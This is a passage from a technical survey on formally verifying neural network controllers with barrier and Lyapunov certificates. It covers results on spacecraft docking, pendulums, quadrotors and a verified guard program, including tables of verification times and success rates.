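In their conference slides, Zhou and Tripakis list finding invariants automatically as future work. Their bridge describes one particular network, so retraining the network requires a new bridge, which takes only seconds to compute. The conditions for the crosswind and vancomycin cases apply to any network. For vancomycin, someone must still determine kₐ, kₑ and V for each patient and run Marabou again with these values. The Rocq proof stays the same, and Sirman and colleagues expect it to work for other drugs taken by mouth.

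Template searches and language models can suggest candidates, and certificate functions are another way to describe a safe set. One can also choose the set first and train the network to keep the system inside it, as *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) does with polytopes. The paper leaves adjusting the polytope during training to future work.

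## Spacecraft docking and pendulum balancing: certificate functions

A certificate function assigns a number to every state. If the number changes in the right way at every step, this proves a property of all traces, however long. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such functions in 1892, but finding one by hand is hard when the loop contains a neural network, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate and then verify it.

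### A number that never turns positive

A barrier function E proves safety. It has to meet three conditions:

- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- E(s) > 0 for every bad state s.
- If E(s) ≤ 0, then E(s') ≤ 0 for every state s' that can follow s.

The states with E ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant that contains no bad state, so the loop is safe for unlimited time.

For the braking cart, the invariant from the hand proof gives the barrier function E = p + 2v − 1 for v ≥ 0. Each step leaves E unchanged, so a cart that starts with speed 0.4 has E = −0.2 at every step.

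### A number that keeps falling

A Lyapunov function V proves that the loop settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. A fall of any size is not always enough, because the falls could shrink and V could level off above zero. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ:

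V(s') ≤ (1 − κ) · V(s).

After n steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its starting value, so V eventually drops below any positive number. If V is close to zero only near the target, the state must approach the target and stay close to it.

The loop that turns the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.8 seemed to diverge when enclosed in upright boxes. The function V = x² + y² avoids this problem. Turning does not change V, and shrinking multiplies V by 0.64, so from the corner (1, 1) V takes the values 2, 1.28, 0.82, 0.52 and so on.

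The same function V also proves safety, because V − 2 is a barrier function. V is at most 2 on the initial square and never rises, but it is above 9 at any state whose first coordinate exceeds 3.

### Training a certificate and checking it

A spacecraft has to reach its docking position and avoid bad states on the way. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, prove both with one function V and three constants, α > β and ε > 0:

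- V is at most β on every initial state.
- V is at least α on every bad state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

A trace starts with V at most β, and V falls until the trace reaches the goal, so V never reaches α. If V has a lowest value m, it can fall by ε at most (β − m)/ε times, so the trace must reach the goal within that many steps.

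To find V, their program alternates between training and checking:

1. Train the controller and the certificate together on sampled states, with a penalty for every violated condition, until no sample violates any.
2. Ask Marabou for a state anywhere in the region that breaks a condition.
3. If Marabou finds one, add several states close to it to the training data and return to step 1. If no such state exists, the proof is complete.

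The first step alone proves nothing, because violations can remain between the samples.

### Docking under a speed limit

The spacecraft weighs 12 kg and moves in a plane near another spacecraft at the origin. Its state has two position and two velocity variables. The controller sets a thrust of up to 1 newton in each direction. The speed must stay below 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre between the two spacecraft. Starting from rest with one thruster at full power, the spacecraft exceeds this limit in under three seconds.

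Docking was easier than obeying the speed limit. Before any certificate training, Mandal and colleagues simulated 4,000 flights for each of several network sizes. Controllers with two layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons always docked, but they obeyed the speed limit in 30%, 5% and 100% of flights, respectively.

The proofs use a controller with two layers of 20 neurons each and a certificate with two layers of 30. When thrust is constant during a step, the spacecraft's next state is a linear function of its current state and the thrust, which suits Marabou. The speed limit is not linear because it involves the length of the velocity vector, so the proofs use a slightly stricter limit with straight edges, like a polygon in place of a circle.

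Training a plain certificate rarely worked, so two techniques were added. The first, filtering, fixes the certificate function V at −10 in the goal and at 1.2 in bad states, and uses a neural network to compute V only in the remaining states. The condition on bad states then holds automatically, and random initial weights can't make V appear to rise on a step into the goal.

The second technique builds a chain of controllers. The innermost controller and its certificate cover a small area around the goal. The next controller only has to bring the spacecraft from further out into the area that the first certificate covers, and then the first controller takes over. The spacecraft always starts at rest. The table shows how many of five training runs ended with a proof within 12 hours:

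| Start within (along each axis) | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate | Last link of a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 5 | – |
| 2 m | 0 | 5 | – |
| 3 m | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 11 m | – | – | 5 |

The largest chain has five controllers and took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest run for each link. The original task starts 150 metres away, so the proof covers only the final approach.

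The proof's bound on docking time is also too loose to be of much use. Mandal and colleagues set β to 1 and ε to one ten-millionth. If V falls no lower than −10, a single certificate guarantees docking within 110 million steps, whereas simulated flights with reasonably large networks took 50 to 60. The guarantee ends at docking because the conditions don't cover steps that start in the goal.

Some other methods did worse on this spacecraft. A graph of cells contained cycles outside the goal even when the cells were small, because the controller behaves unpredictably at speeds near zero. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, k-induction succeeded but reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee.

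### Pendulums and quadrotors

Yang and colleagues aim for a large region of attraction, the set of states from which the loop settles at the target. They pick a box of states and a limit ρ, then check that every state in the box meets one of two conditions:

- V is at least ρ.
- V falls by the fraction κ in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

The certified region is the part of the box where V is below ρ. If a state is in this region, the next state has a lower V and stays in the box, so it is also in the region.

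Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, then certified only the largest set of the form "V is below some limit" that fits inside the box. Suppose each step multiplies two state variables by 0.9, V is the sum of their squares, and the box is a square. The older method certifies only the largest circle inside the square, 79% of its area, while the new conditions certify the whole square. For a quadrotor, a proof was possible only with the new conditions. Training with the old condition never eliminated the violations, probably because the box contained states from which the controller could not recover.

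They check these conditions with Yang and colleagues' extended version of α,β-CROWN, the bound-propagation verifier that performed poorly on the taxiing aircraft. It applies branch-and-bound to the box, preferably cutting at the target, because V hardly changes there and the bounds must be very tight. A binary search then finds the largest ρ that passes.

Unlike Mandal and colleagues, they don't run the verifier during training. They start from random states and repeatedly move them in the direction that increases the violation most. This can miss violations, but it is fast on a graphics processor, and the verifier catches the rest at the end. These are the systems they certified:

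| Loop | State variables | Controller layers | Certificate | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | network (16, 16, 8) | 33 s |
| Car following a path | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | network (16, 16, 8) | 39 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 8, 8 | quadratic formula | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | quadratic formula | 94 s |
| Quadrotor with a distance sensor | 8 | 8, 8 | quadratic formula | 8.9 h |

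In the last two loops, the controller can't measure the full state, so another network with two layers of 8 neurons estimates it. The estimation errors count as additional state variables. Yang and colleagues describe their certificates as the first formal ones of their kind for such loops.

The angle-only pendulum's motor can hold it still only up to about 19 degrees from upright. Beyond that, the controller has to use the pendulum's own motion. The box for this proof extends to 72 degrees on either side. For the first quadrotor, the box covers positions up to 0.75 metres from the target, tilts up to 90 degrees and speeds up to 4 metres per second. For the quadrotor with the sensor, it covers only 10 centimetres above and below the desired height, tilts up to 36 degrees and vertical speeds up to 0.2 metres per second. In each case, the certified region is only part of the box.

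They also found an error in an earlier tool, DITL, that shows how much results depend on which states are checked. When verifying a hovering aircraft with six state variables, DITL was supposed to skip only a cube around the target, where all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value. Its code instead skipped every state where at least one variable was below 0.1 in absolute value. With each variable between −1 and 1, this leaves about 47% of the box unchecked (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). After its developers corrected the code, DITL no longer managed to train a controller for this aircraft.

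### Is the second network just a second problem?

Marzari and colleagues object that certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Someone has to verify the certificate as well as the controller, with all the usual difficulties of network verification. The proof also depends on a model of the plant.

Each condition spans only one step, so the spacecraft query contains the controller once and the certificate twice, for the states before and after the step. That makes 40 + 2 · 60 = 160 neurons. Following a typical 50-step docking directly would require 50 copies of the controller, or 2,000 neurons, and the result would cover only those 50 steps.

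I find no similar reduction in the number of states to check, however, and judging by the table above, this number seems to be the main reason for long running times. The conditions must hold throughout a region, including states that no trace reaches. The quadrotor with the sensor took hours even though its controller has only 16 neurons.

Both teams also trained the controller together with its certificate, so the controller comes with a proof. This is easier than proving that an existing controller is safe. Failing to find a certificate is weak evidence about whether the loop is safe. For example, no filtered certificate covered starting points up to 4 metres away, but the chains then covered them in every run.

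The certificate can also be a quadratic formula instead of a network, so that it adds no neurons to the query. Yang and colleagues used one for the quadrotors. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, a follow-up to their work, also uses quadratic formulas for some of its systems.

### Two results from 2025

*Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) uses an even simpler certificate, a weighted sum of the state variables. The method applies to linear plants whose variables never become negative, and it bounds the controller between two linear functions of its input. Two matrix tests complete the proof. The first uses the lower function to show that the variables stay non-negative, and the second uses the upper function to show that they shrink to zero. The plant's coefficients may be uncertain within given ranges,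 and measurements and commands may arrive with any constant delay.

An example with one variable x shows why the length of the delay need not matter. Suppose x changes at the rate −2x(t) + x(t − τ), where τ is the delay, and its largest value so far is a positive number M. Whenever x equals M, its rate of change is at most −2M + M = −M, so x falls again for any value of τ.

Montazeri and Siami report that their tests ran orders of magnitude faster than an established method and certified cases where that method failed. But the tests can succeed only if each variable would shrink on its own with all the others at zero, which excludes many machines. Position doesn't shrink this way, because an object at rest stays where it is. The pendulum and the spacecraft therefore fail the tests when position and velocity are the state variables. The tests are a more natural fit for concentrations, which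 can't be negative.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) covers neural network barrier functions in continuous time. The condition concerns the barrier function's rate of change, because continuous time has no next state to compare with. This rate depends on the network's gradient, which is a product of matrices, one for each layer. Products are not linear, so the method bounds each one with linear formulas. For example, if x ≥ a and y ≥ b, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ bx + ay − ab.

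Earlier branch-and-bound methods, including one by Hu and colleagues (2024), worked only with ReLU barrier functions. The new method also works with smooth ones, and Vertovec and colleagues report that it verifies larger networks than general solvers can.

The result is about the plant, not a particular controller, and shows that in every state of the safe set, some permitted command keeps the loop inside. Suppose a cart in continuous time moves at a speed of at most 0.5 and can brake at any rate up to 0.25. On the edge p + 2v = 1, braking at v/2 is enough to stay inside, and the brakes can always do this because v/2 is at most 0.25. A network that never brakes would still let the cart leave the set, so a guarantee for the running system requires something to override such a network.

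### A verified program as a guard

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) add such a guard and leave the network unverified. They look for a simple program that roughly imitates the network, and prove that the program is safe. For one pendulum, the program's command is −12.05 · angle − 5.87 · angular speed.

The search has three steps:

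1. Simulate a program with adjustable coefficients, and change them until its commands resemble the network's. Bad states carry a large penalty.
2. Look for a polynomial barrier function for this program. The search requires that E never rises in any step, which is stricter than necessary but gives linear inequalities in the polynomial's unknown coefficients, so efficient solvers can handle them.
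3. If no barrier function turns up, halve the range of starting states and try again. Then find another program for the states left over, until the programs together cover all starting states.

While the machine runs, the guard predicts the state that the network's next command would produce. If that state is inside the proven invariant, the guard lets the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's command, which is proven to keep the state inside the invariant. The combined loop therefore stays safe for unlimited time, whatever the network does.

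Zhu and colleagues tested this on 15 systems, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven systems, the network never failed even without a guard. The other eight include these:

| System | State variables | Failures without the guard | Interventions by the guard | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
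| Oscillator with a filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

The guard prevented all of these failures. Even for the oscillator, it intervened in under 2% of the steps. The networks had up to 1,200 neurons, far more than the certified controllers above, but their size hardly matters because the guard only needs their output. The systems could also have more state variables because the proof concerns a short formula instead of a network.

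The simple program can also run the machine alone, but it performs worse. On the cart-pole, it averaged 1,913 steps to settle, compared with 681 for the guarded network. The network also helped to find the program. Zhu and colleagues failed to train a linear controller directly for a pendulum with a weak motor, but imitating a network quickly produced one that worked.

A more flexible barrier function restricts the network less but takes more computation to find and evaluate. For the pendulum, polynomials of degree 2 gave no proof within two hours, while those of degree 4 gave one in 23 seconds. For the eight cars, the search took nine minutes with degree 4 and did not finish within the time limit with degree 8.

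The guarantee depends on the guard's predictions, which come from the plant's equations. The experiments advanced these equations in steps of 0.01 seconds and assumed a constant rate of change within each step, which can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear plants. If the plant changes, the guard needs a new proof. After Zhu and colleagues lengthened the cart-pole's pole by 15 centimetres, finding a new program and barrier function took four minutes. Training the large network they used for this test had taken at least 25 minutes.
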